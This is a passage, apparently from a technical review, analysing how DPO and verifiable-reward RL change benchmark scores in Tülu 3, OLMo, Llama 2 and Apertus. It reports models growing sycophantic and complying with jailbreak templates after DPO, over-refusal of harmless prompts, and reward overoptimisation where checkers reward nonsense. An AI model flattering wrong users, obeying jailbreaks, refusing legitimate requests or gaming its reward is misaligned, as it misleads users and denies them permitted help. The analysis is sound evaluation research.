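| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 66.1 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 71.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO: Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 67.4 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 72.5 | 59.3 |
| DPO: Llama 3B over 1B | 68.8 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 75.0 | 61.1 |
| DPO: Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 69.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 63.4 |
| DPO: original Tülu 3 pairs | 69.8 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 63.0 |

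The best of these cheap datasets matched the original, whose GPT-4o ratings had cost about $10,000. It also matched OLMo 2's preference data on the 7B model, with scores of 55.0 and 54.8 respectively.

The label "weak" fits the small models' average scores better than their scores on individual tests. All three already beat Tülu 3 8B SFT on MATH, where some of the largest gains occurred. With the Llama pairs, scores rose by an average of 8.4 points on the four tests where the 3B model was stronger than Tülu 3 8B SFT, and by 1.3 points on the seven where it was weaker. Much of the improvement could therefore be ordinary learning from a model that was already better at those tests. The Qwen 1.5B pairs support the hypothesis most clearly, because Qwen 1.5B scores almost 10 points below Tülu 3 8B SFT on GSM8K, yet training on its responses still raised the GSM8K score by 3.8 points.

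A simplified model gives a mathematical reason why this can work. Let a student θ₀ and two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, be linear classifiers that label a random input x as 0 or 1, and let θ* be the true classifier. For logistic regression, the gradient of log p(y | x) is (y − p)x, where p is the student's own predicted probability of label 1. Subtracting the gradient for the rejected label from the one for the preferred label cancels p and leaves (y_c − y_r)x. Inputs on which the teachers agree contribute nothing. Averaged over normally distributed inputs, the rest point in the direction

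$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between the three classifiers and θ*. A higher cosine means higher accuracy. A small step along v improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0$$

where e₀ and e_v are the parts of the student's normalised weights and of v that are perpendicular to the truth. The first term is positive whenever the preferred teacher is the better one and the student isn't yet perfect, however bad both teachers are. The second measures whether the step reinforces the student's existing errors. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and the term is close to zero. Real language models trained on similar text may share errors, so the proof makes the hypothesis plausible without establishing it for them.

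Geng and colleagues built 21 preference datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and GPT-4o rated samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Scores after DPO rose as the rating gap between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Once the preferred responses came from a model as good as the student, better ones added little. These results fit the small differences between judges in Tülu 3 and are also compatible with UltraFeedback's weakness at 70B, where many preferred responses would fall below the student's level.

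Training Tülu 3 8B to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 14B or 32B model made it worse, and the preferred and rejected responses both became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own.

DPO can also amplify unintended differences between the paired responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the preference data for OLMo 3 7B, in which 125,000 pairs contrast responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and another 125,000 rely on a GPT judge. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong, more than doubled during DPO. Training on the pairs chosen by model size alone produced a higher rate than training on the judged pairs.

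## Safety, refusal and truthfulness scores across the stages

DPO lowered the safety average of all seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models and raised the TruthfulQA scores of the six evaluated on it. Both changes are hard to interpret, because a model can improve most of its safety scores by refusing more often, whether or not refusing is the right response, and can improve its TruthfulQA score without any gain in factual knowledge.

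### Llama 2's safety results and who scored them

Touvron and colleagues ran the automatic benchmarks TruthfulQA and ToxiGen on the Llama 2 base models and the finished chat models. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of written answers that are both truthful and informative. The ToxiGen score is the percentage of responses that are toxic.

| Size | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: chat | ToxiGen: base | ToxiGen: chat |
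|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.3 | 57.0 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| 13B | 41.9 | 62.2 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| 34B | 43.5 | 67.2 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| 70B | 50.2 | 64.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 |

Instruction tuning had smaller effects on two other 7B models, Falcon and MPT. Their instruction-tuned versions scored only 2.1 and 0.9 points higher on TruthfulQA than the base models, and toxicity fell by 6 or 7 points. The separate effects of SFT and RLHF on Llama 2-Chat's truthfulness and toxicity scores are unknown, as they are for its other scores.

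The team trained six versions of Llama 2 to test whether safety training makes a model less helpful. All six used the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, but each used a different share of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. As the safety data grew, the average safety score rose and the very unsafe responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. The team suggests that helpfulness didn't fall because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data.

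Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so the experiment can detect only problems that those models penalise. It missed at least one, an increase in false refusals as the safety data grew. These are refusals of legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns, and the team trained a classifier to count them. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% with all the safety data, but were much more common on 210 borderline prompts that only look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Touvron and colleagues concede that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far".

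In a separate test with about 2,000 adversarial prompts, three human annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a safety violation. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other models tested. The test compares finished assistants, so it doesn't measure what any training stage changed. It also counts an unhelpful refusal as safe. Falcon and the 34B Llama 2-Chat both had violation rates of about 4%, but Falcon's average rating was much lower because it tended to give short, unhelpful answers.

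Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke unsafe responses, provides the human evidence closest to a before-and-after comparison. Over several rounds of attacks and retraining, the number of prompts that succeeded against the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

### Jailbreaks account for most of Tülu 3's decline

In four of the six tests behind the Tülu 3 safety average, the model should always refuse. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, and WildJailbreakTest has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. A separate model called WildGuard decides whether each response is a refusal. Lambert and colleagues report these scores by stage:

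| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| WildGuardTest (direct and adversarial requests) | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger (13 kinds of jailbreak) | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now (jailbreak templates) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
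| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

The Do-Anything-Now test places harmful requests from HarmBench inside jailbreak templates, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Its score fell by about 26 points at both sizes, accounting for 57% of the net decline in the average at 8B and 70% at 70B. By Sida Wang's rule, the noise threshold for the test's 300 prompts is about 5 points, so the drop is far too large to be noise from the choice of prompts.

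The finished 8B model still refuses 94.7% of HarmBench requests when they come without a jailbreak template. It seems to detect most harmful requests, but it often complies when the same kind of request comes inside a jailbreak.

At 70B, nearly all of the Do-Anything-Now loss occurred during DPO. At 8B, DPO cost 18.6 points and RLVR another 7.7.

Ranking models by their safety average obscures Tülu 3 70B's weakness on Do-Anything-Now. Its average is higher than those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (76.5) and Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct (87.0), but it scores only 67.7 on Do-Anything-Now, while Llama scores 80.0 and Qwen scores 93.3.

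The average is also a poor measure of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100 on four tests and 44 on XSTest. On WildJailbreakTest it would score 50 if the harmful and harmless parts are weighted equally, or 90 if every prompt is weighted equally. Its average would then be 82 or 89, about the same as those of the finished Tülu 3 models.

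### Why the safety scores fell

The rise on XSTest suggests that the later stages reduced over-refusal. If DPO made the model more willing to comply in general, that would explain both the higher XSTest score and the lower jailbreak scores. But the evidence is weak, because the 8B model's gain of 2.9 points amounts to 13 prompts, barely above a noise threshold of about 2.5 points. The 70B model gained 3.8 points during DPO and lost 2.5 of them during RLVR.

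The 8B SFT model also had little over-refusal to remove, at least on XSTest. Even if all of its mistakes there were refusals of harmless prompts, it refused no more than 17% of those prompts. Separate scores for the harmful and harmless prompts would show how much of the gain came from less over-refusal.

Less safety data in the later stages is another possible cause. This fits RLVR, whose prompts cover only mathematics and checkable instructions. It is less clear whether DPO also has less safety data than SFT. Safety prompts make up 11.8% of the SFT data and 15% of the prompts listed for preference tuning, but each final preference mixture uses only part of that list.

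The way GPT-4o rated the preference data may matter more than the amount of safety data. None of its four ratings measured harmlessness. Under the instructions for the honesty rating, a refusal counts as a sign of uncertainty, and a response that declines to answer gets 3 out of 5. A refusal would probably also score poorly on helpfulness and instruction following. If GPT-4o followed these instructions literally, some pairs would have taught the model to prefer answering a harmful request over refusing it. But GPT-4o may have marked down harmful answers anyway. The preference data is public, so outsiders could count how often the preferred response complies with a harmful request.

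The dataset comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* partly tests how preference data affects safety. Some datasets sharply lowered the safety score and others slightly raised it, so DPO doesn't necessarily lower it. The experiment measured toxicity and XSTest performance but not resistance to jailbreaks.

Better instruction following is a less convincing explanation, even though jailbreak templates are instructions, because IFEval rose far more at 8B than at 70B during DPO, while the Do-Anything-Now score fell more at 70B.

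Lambert and colleagues' model selection did little to prevent the decline in safety scores. They chose preference mixtures by their average score on the development tests and their performance on targeted skills. At 8B, the 5.9-point safety loss during DPO lowered the twelve-test average by 0.5 points, while the AlpacaEval gain raised it by 1.8. They then chose the final 8B checkpoint for its MATH and IFEval scores. One preference mixture included pairs from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should not comply, but it ranked tenth of 14 by average score.

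The SFT model's high starting score may also exaggerate the later drop in safety. Its training mixture includes 100,000 examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which come from the same projects as two of the six safety tests. The team removed overlapping prompts, but the model was still trained on similar attacks, and its safety average was much lower when the safety data was left out. Safety is also the only core skill without an unseen test in the Tülu 3 suite, so it is unclear how well the SFT model would resist new attacks.

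OLMo 2's safety average also fell during DPO at all four sizes, so the decline isn't specific to Llama 3.1. The average alone doesn't show whether jailbreaks were again the main cause.

### What TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written to draw out falsehoods that models learn by imitating human text, such as the superstition that smashing a mirror brings bad luck. Each question comes with several true and false reference answers.

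In the original task, the model writes its own answer. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. Llama 2 and the first two Tülu reports therefore also require answers to be informative. Lin and colleagues found that a person with internet access answered 94% of the questions truthfully and 87% both truthfully and informatively.

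Tülu 3 uses a multiple-choice version in which the model writes nothing. For each question q, the scoring program finds the probability that the model assigns to the text of every true answer T_q and every false answer F_q, then calculates

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{\sum_{a\in T_q} p_\theta(a\mid q)}{\sum_{a\in T_q\cup F_q} p_\theta(a\mid q)}$$

This version is called MC2. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes a stricter version, MC1, which has one true option per question and gives credit only if the model assigns that option the highest probability. MC2 scores can't be compared with the Llama 2 results above, which come from written answers.

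Suppose a question has two true answers with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 and one false answer with a probability of 0.06. The score is 0.04/0.10, or 40%. If training halves the probability of the false answer, the score rises to 57%, even though the true answers are no more likely.

Random guessing gives a fairly high score on this test. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) counts an average of 3.47 true and 4.12 false answers per question, so a model that found them all equally likely would score roughly 46%. After SFT, Tülu 3 8B was no better than guessing, at 46.8, while the 70B model was about 10 points above the guessing level. DPO raised the 8B and 70B scores by 9.3 and 12.2 points, respectively. RLVR then lowered them by 1.1 and 0.3 points, which is within the noise.

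### Why TruthfulQA rises without better factual recall

During DPO, Tülu 3's TruthfulQA scores improved, but its PopQA scores stayed flat at 8B and fell slightly at 70B. PopQA requires the model to produce the right answer itself, while MC2, the TruthfulQA metric, compares the probabilities the model assigns to answers it is given.

DPO can change those probabilities directly through the preference data. GPT-4o rated every response for honesty and truthfulness, so the preferred responses probably corrected misconceptions and avoided unsupported claims more often than the rejected ones. A model could learn to do this without learning new facts. Leaked questions are a less likely cause, since Tülu 3 used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts.

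The score can also rise if training exaggerates the model's existing preferences between answers. Suppose true answers have a total probability of 0.04 and false ones 0.03, for a score of 57%. If training squares the ratio between them, from 4:3 to 16:9, the score rises to 64%, although true answers were already more probable. Preference tuning can have this effect. Touvron and colleagues found that after RLHF, Llama 2-Chat tended to repeat the same answer to a factual question even when they sampled more randomly. This explanation fits Tülu 3 70B better than the 8B model, which started near the guessing level and had no overall lean towards true answers to strengthen.

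The wording of the reference answers may be another cause. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate true from false TruthfulQA answers without seeing the questions. It used only six features, including the number of negative words, the rate of hedging and the length of the answer. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the count of negative words, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. A model that learned to prefer cautious or negative statements could therefore gain points without knowing more about the subject.

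Namjoo and colleagues also point out that a negative answer is often appropriate, because the questions are about misconceptions. Their classifier shows that the shortcut exists but doesn't show that DPO-trained models use it. They used the newer two-choice version of the benchmark, while Tülu 3 used the older version with several answers. They released a cleaned set of 476 question pairs in which the six features are almost useless. Running the public Tülu 3 checkpoints from before and after DPO on this set would test whether the gain depends on wording.

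According to Namjoo and colleagues, Turner and Kurzeja reported in 2025 that test-taking tricks, such as picking the odd one out, worked on the older multiple-choice version. Lin and colleagues responded by releasing the two-choice version. Chandak and colleagues then trained a small language model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it chose correctly 83% of the time.

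*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) detected 47% of TruthfulQA online and found that such exposure tends to inflate accuracy across the benchmarks it checked. If the base model was trained on the answers, its scores could be too high both before and after DPO.

TruthfulQA also doesn't test whether a model keeps a true answer when the user disagrees, so it wouldn't detect the rise in sycophantic agreement during OLMo 3 7B's DPO stage. A TruthfulQA gain is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has become more truthful in conversation.

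### Toxicity falls mostly during SFT

Toxicity scores depend heavily on each report's ToxiGen setup. The original LLaMA 7B scores 23.0 in the Llama 2 report and 85.4 in the Tülu 1 report, so only comparisons within a report are reliable.

Wang and colleagues found that the choice of SFT data makes a large difference. The table shows scores for versions of LLaMA 13B, each trained on a single dataset. TruthfulQA again measures whether written answers are truthful and informative.

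| Training data | ToxiGen (lower is better) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.6 | 23.6 |
| SuperNI | 77.3 | 26.2 |
| Flan V2 | 61.4 | 33.4 |
| CoT | 43.9 | 35.5 |
| Open Assistant | 5.2 | 48.6 |

After training on any of the three datasets of academic tasks, the model still often produced toxic text. Training on Open Assistant's volunteer conversations nearly eliminated toxic output and gave the largest TruthfulQA gain.

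Some of this improvement may come from over-refusal. Wang and colleagues noticed that their larger models trained on GPT-written data almost never produced toxic text, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes did. They suspect the models had overfitted to refusals and rejected anything moderately toxic. ToxiGen can't test this, because it counts a refusal as a non-toxic response.

DPO lowered toxicity further in both Tülu 2 and the original OLMo:

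| Model | ToxiGen after SFT | ToxiGen after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

OLMo's base model scored 81.4, so SFT accounted for 84% of the total decline. On Llama 2 7B, replacing the Tülu 1 SFT mixture with the Tülu 2 mixture lowered toxicity from 39.9 to 7.0. At 70B, both mixtures brought the score to almost zero, so DPO had little room to improve it.

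DPO doesn't guarantee low toxicity. Ivison and colleagues measured a toxicity score of 64.0 for Zephyr, higher than Tülu 2's, even though Tülu 2 used Zephyr's DPO settings and preference data. The models have different SFT data and base models, and either could explain the gap. The SFT data is a plausible cause because it changed toxicity so much in the Tülu experiments.

DPO lowered toxicity in the older recipes but weakened resistance to jailbreaks in Tülu 3. These results are compatible because a model can avoid hateful text in response to ordinary prompts, and so have a toxicity score near zero, but still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

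The headline results for some newer models leave out safety. Ettinger and colleagues introduce OLMo 3.1 Think 32B with a comparison of ten models on 16 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat. None of the tests measures refusals, toxicity or resistance to jailbreaks.

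## What reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds and costs

The last stage of Tülu 3 trains on only three kinds of prompt, so it shows more clearly than SFT or DPO how training on a few skills affects the others.

### How the Tülu 3 stage works

RLVR starts from a model already trained with DPO. The GSM8K and MATH training questions come with solved examples like those in the benchmarks' prompts. For instruction following, Lambert and colleagues added checkable constraints to random instructions from the Tülu 2 SFT data. The model writes a response, and a program checks it, using the benchmark's scoring rules for mathematics answers and a separate test for each type of constraint.

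A correct answer receives a fixed reward of 10, and a response cut off by the length limit receives a penalty of 10. The prompts and checks copy those of the benchmarks, so training covers the expected answer format as well as the mathematics.

PPO turns these rewards into changes in the probability of each token. A second network, the value model, predicts the reward that an unfinished response will earn. The advantage A_t measures how much better the response turned out than the value model predicted at token t. PPO then minimises

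$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π_old is the version of the model that wrote the response. When the advantage is positive, making the token more likely lowers the loss, but only until ρ_t reaches 1 + ε. The 405B run set ε to 0.2, so a batch of responses stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%. The KL penalty works over a longer distance, because it measures drift from the original DPO model.

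The value model worked best when it started as a copy of a general reward model. But adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results noisier and generally worse. The final runs took 65 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8B model, 60 hours on 48 GPUs for the 70B model, and 46 hours on 256 GPUs for the 405B model.

### Score changes at 8B, 70B and 405B

The table gives the change from the DPO model to the final model. Bold marks the tests whose training prompts the run used.

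| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | **+3.3** | **0.0** | +1.3 |
| MATH | **+1.7** | **+0.7** | **+7.4** |
| IFEval | **+1.3** | **+0.6** | +1.0 |
| MMLU | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| PopQA | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.1 | −0.3 | not run |
| BBH | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| DROP | +0.1 | +0.2 | not run |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| HumanEval+ | +0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
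| Safety | −1.7 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

At 8B, GSM8K rose from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4. By Sida Wang's rule, the noise thresholds for these tests are about 1.9, 1.4 and 3 points. The GSM8K gain is well above its threshold, the MATH gain is barely above, and the IFEval gain could be chance. The drops on MMLU and TruthfulQA are also small enough to be noise. The safety loss came mainly from jailbreak prompts.

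Scores barely changed at 70B. Lambert and colleagues point out that GSM8K was already close to its ceiling at 93.5, but MATH started at 62.3 and still gained only 0.7 points. The KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout the run, which they attribute to a low learning rate. With a higher learning rate, the KL divergence rose sharply and the average score fell.

The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the 405B run used the same one and raised MATH from 59.9 to 67.3 in 75 steps. That run differed in other ways. It trained only on MATH questions, because GSM8K was near its ceiling and the constraint data had helped little in early trials. Its KL penalty was weaker (β of 0.05 instead of 0.7). It also started from a model whose MATH score had dropped by 3.5 points during DPO, so nearly half the gain made up for that loss. The team stopped the run because of computing limits,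 while the MATH score was still rising.

### Overoptimisation and the choice of checkpoint

Overoptimisation happens when further training on a reward makes a model worse at things the reward doesn't measure. For example, if a prompt asks for three paragraphs and the reward program only counts paragraphs, three paragraphs of nonsense get full marks. In test runs by Lambert and colleagues, a weaker KL penalty let the model drift further from its starting point, and average scores usually fell as the drift increased. In one set of runs, though, the model that had drifted furthest had the best average score.

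The formula behind DPO shows how little drift the reward itself requires. With the checker's reward v in place of r, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,v(x,y)/\beta}$$

Before rescaling, this multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^(10/β). Even with β at 0.7, the factor is about 1.6 million, so a model that starts out answering a question correctly one time in a thousand would end up answering it correctly almost every time. The required KL divergence is about log(1/p), where p is the starting model's probability of a correct answer, or 1.6 for a question it gets right one time in five.

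Drift beyond that point brings no extra reward, which fits the team's finding that a larger KL divergence didn't reliably mean a higher reward on GSM8K and MATH. Real training also doesn't reach the ideal policy directly, because each update changes the model's responses to prompts the checker never scores.

Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, well above the released model, but they tended to do worse on other tests and had lower averages. The published scores therefore depend on when the team stopped training.

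The team tested the 8B model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval, which inflates those two scores. If ten equally good checkpoints have scores with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score will overstate the model's ability by about 0.8 points on average. Subtracting that much would put the 8B model's MATH gain below the noise threshold. The GSM8K gain is more trustworthy because it is larger and GSM8K was not used directly to choose the checkpoint.

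Reward on the training questions does not reliably predict test scores. When RLVR started from a weaker SFT model instead of a DPO model, it reached the same training reward, but with a larger KL divergence and usually lower test scores.

### Longer training in OLMo 3

PPO's value model increases the computation needed for training, so the team used a small 8B value model for the 405B model. They suggested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model, as an alternative. Tülu 3.1, a later version of the recipe, switched to GRPO, and Ettinger and colleagues used a modified form for OLMo 3.

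GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward r_i with the rest of the group. In its basic form, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, if two of eight responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups and sample others to keep the batch full. They also weight every token in a batch equally.

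The roughly 100,000 prompts cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Chat prompts have no single correct answer, so the stage combines verifiable rewards with scores from a judge model. The table tracks the benchmark scores of the 7B reasoning model, OLMo 3 Think, each averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Change during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
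| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | +2.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | −3.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | +1.9 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 | +4.5 |
| BBH | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 | +2.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | +5.9 |
| AGIEval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 81.5 | +2.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 | −1.5 |
| MBPP+ | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.7 | +1.7 |
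| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | +0.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | +12.3 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | +13.3 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | +3.0 |
| PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | −1.0 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 | −2.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | +1.5 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | +3.0 |

The average score rose by 2.8 points during RL, but the two instruction-following tests accounted for more than half of that gain. The other fifteen tests rose by 1.4 points on average. Coding scores barely improved, even though code was one of the rewarded domains. LiveCodeBench had risen by 7.3 points during DPO and stayed flat during RL. Of the other two coding tests, one rose slightly and the other fell slightly.

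The effect on competition mathematics is just as unclear, since scores fell on one year's AIME problems and rose by a smaller amount on the next year's. The drops on GPQA and PopQA cancelled part of the gains from DPO. The GPQA drop is right at the noise threshold for three-run averages, based on the team's measurements, and the AlpacaEval gain is below its threshold of about 1.9.

RL also added little to the model's MATH score, which was already 94.4 after SFT. The SFT data contains about 2.3 million examples, many of them long mathematical solutions that other reasoning models wrote. The RL gain on MATH may be small partly because the score was already near the maximum, but the OMEGA score had much more room to improve and rose by only 4.5 points.

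The 32B model seems to follow the same pattern. After DPO, it scored 80.6 on IFEval and 81.9 on LiveCodeBench. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which then went through a long RL run, scored 93.8 and 83.3. The two pairs of scores come from separate tables, so differences in testing could account for some of the changes. The team first stopped RL at 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 for the 3.1 release and found that performance hadn't levelled off.

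Ettinger and colleagues report that RL improved OLMo 3 Instruct's performance while preserving the concise style the model had learned in preference tuning.

### Changing the order of the stages

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe that runs RL before preference tuning. The recipe comes from a Swiss collaboration led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, so it offers a check on the Allen Institute's results. That check is only partly independent because the projects share a core contributor and Apertus reuses some of the institute's prompts.

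The RL stage uses 349,300 prompts, including 100,000 in mathematics, 80,000 in instruction following and 37,200 in code. Most of the rest are reasoning puzzles in 12 languages, image tasks and questions about tables. A program checks every answer, and a coding solution earns a reward only if it passes all its tests. The table shows the changes in each stage with the model's optional thinking mode turned off.

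| Test | 8B after SFT | RL | DPO | 70B after SFT | RL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 35.2 | +4.5 | +4.9 | 38.0 | +7.8 | +7.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | +2.5 | +1.2 | 78.6 | +6.1 | +0.1 |
| IFEval | 80.2 | +5.6 | +3.8 | 83.5 | +7.3 | −1.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 26.1 | +5.1 | +6.7 | 38.3 | +11.4 | +13.9 |
| BBH | 67.9 | +1.2 | +2.0 | 72.4 | +2.8 | −8.5 |
| MMLU | 65.8 | +0.8 | +4.1 | 75.1 | −3.1 | +5.2 |
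| HumanEval | 85.3 | +0.7 | −2.8 | 89.6 | +2.2 | −3.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.0 | +0.6 | +12.1 | 22.6 | +3.3 | +33.5 |
| Average of 37 tests | 47.3 | +2.0 | +5.5 | 52.2 | +3.1 | +5.9 |

RL improved Apertus 70B's mathematics and instruction following far more than it improved Tülu 3 70B's, so a large model's gains from RL aren't necessarily small. The starting score again seems to matter, since Apertus 70B began RL at 38.0 on MATH and Tülu 3 70B began at 62.3, although the two teams' test settings may differ.

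These gains remained after later preference tuning, which raised MATH by about as much as RL had and, at 8B, added to the IFEval gain. Xu and colleagues credit RL with most of the improvement in reasoning and instruction following, using ACPBench as their example for reasoning. Their scores support this for instruction following, but DPO raised ACPBench more than RL did at both sizes.

Another experiment tested whether the checker is essential. It compared RL with two kinds of DPO, all starting from the same 8B SFT model. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of responses, mostly from other models. Online DPO keeps sampling new responses from the model being trained, and a judge model picks the best and the worst.

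| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF (several turns) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RL | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RL, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched RL on IFEval without a constraint checker, while offline DPO had no effect. RL kept a small lead on Multi-IF, and combining RL with online DPO gave the best scores. For instruction following, training on the model's own current responses seems to matter more than having a program score them, though verifiable rewards may still be more reliable or require fewer resources.

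Ettinger and colleagues argue that preference tuning with DPO extends a model's reasoning beyond what SFT can teach and makes the RL stage more effective. Tülu 3 supports part of this claim, since starting RL from the DPO model led to higher test scores than starting from a weaker SFT model. Apertus shows that RL can work well without a DPO stage before it, but nobody there ran the two stages in the opposite order on the same model.

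### One domain at a time or all together

When Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR separately on GSM8K, MATH and constraint prompts, each run improved the matching test, but this didn't guarantee a higher average. The 405B run used only MATH questions. Its GSM8K score rose by 1.3 points, just above the noise threshold, and its HumanEval score fell by 1.3, or about two problems. A narrow reward therefore didn't cause broad damage in a run of 75 steps, though it might in a longer one.

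Other teams organise the domains differently. OLMo 3 Think and Apertus mix them in one run. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a serial recipe for GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. The model goes through SFT, then separate RL stages for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three for agent tasks, and finally RLHF. The developers order the stages by how reliable the rewards are and filter prompts by difficulty. The filtering suits GRPO, because a prompt that the model always solves or always fails gives no signal.

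The final Rufus-Air model improves on the official post-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air. That comparison covers the whole recipe, including different SFT data, so it isn't evidence that separate RL stages beat a mixed one. OLMo 3 allows a more direct test, because Ettinger and colleagues released four 7B models trained with RL directly from the base model, one each for mathematics, code, instruction following and general prompts, and a fifth trained on a mixture.

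### Transfer beyond the rewarded tasks

Tülu 3's unseen tests give weak evidence of transfer. During RLVR alone, the 8B model gained 2.4 points on DeepMind Mathematics, slightly more than on MATH, but only 0.4 on IFEval-OOD. On tests of unrewarded skills, GPQA rose by 4.5 points, AGIEval fell by 2.5 and BigCodeBench fell by 2.1, a difference of three problems. At 70B, GPQA and AGIEval didn't change, and no other unseen score in these five areas changed by more than 1.4 points.

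Instruction following transferred to unfamiliar constraints much better in OLMo 3 than in Tülu 3. OLMo 3's IFBench score rose by 13.3 points, slightly more than its IFEval score. The difference between the two models suggests that later recipes produce a more general skill, perhaps because they train models on a wider range of constraints for longer. OLMo 3 also gained 5.9 points on ZebraLogic, which is further evidence of transfer because logic puzzles are not one of its four RL domains.

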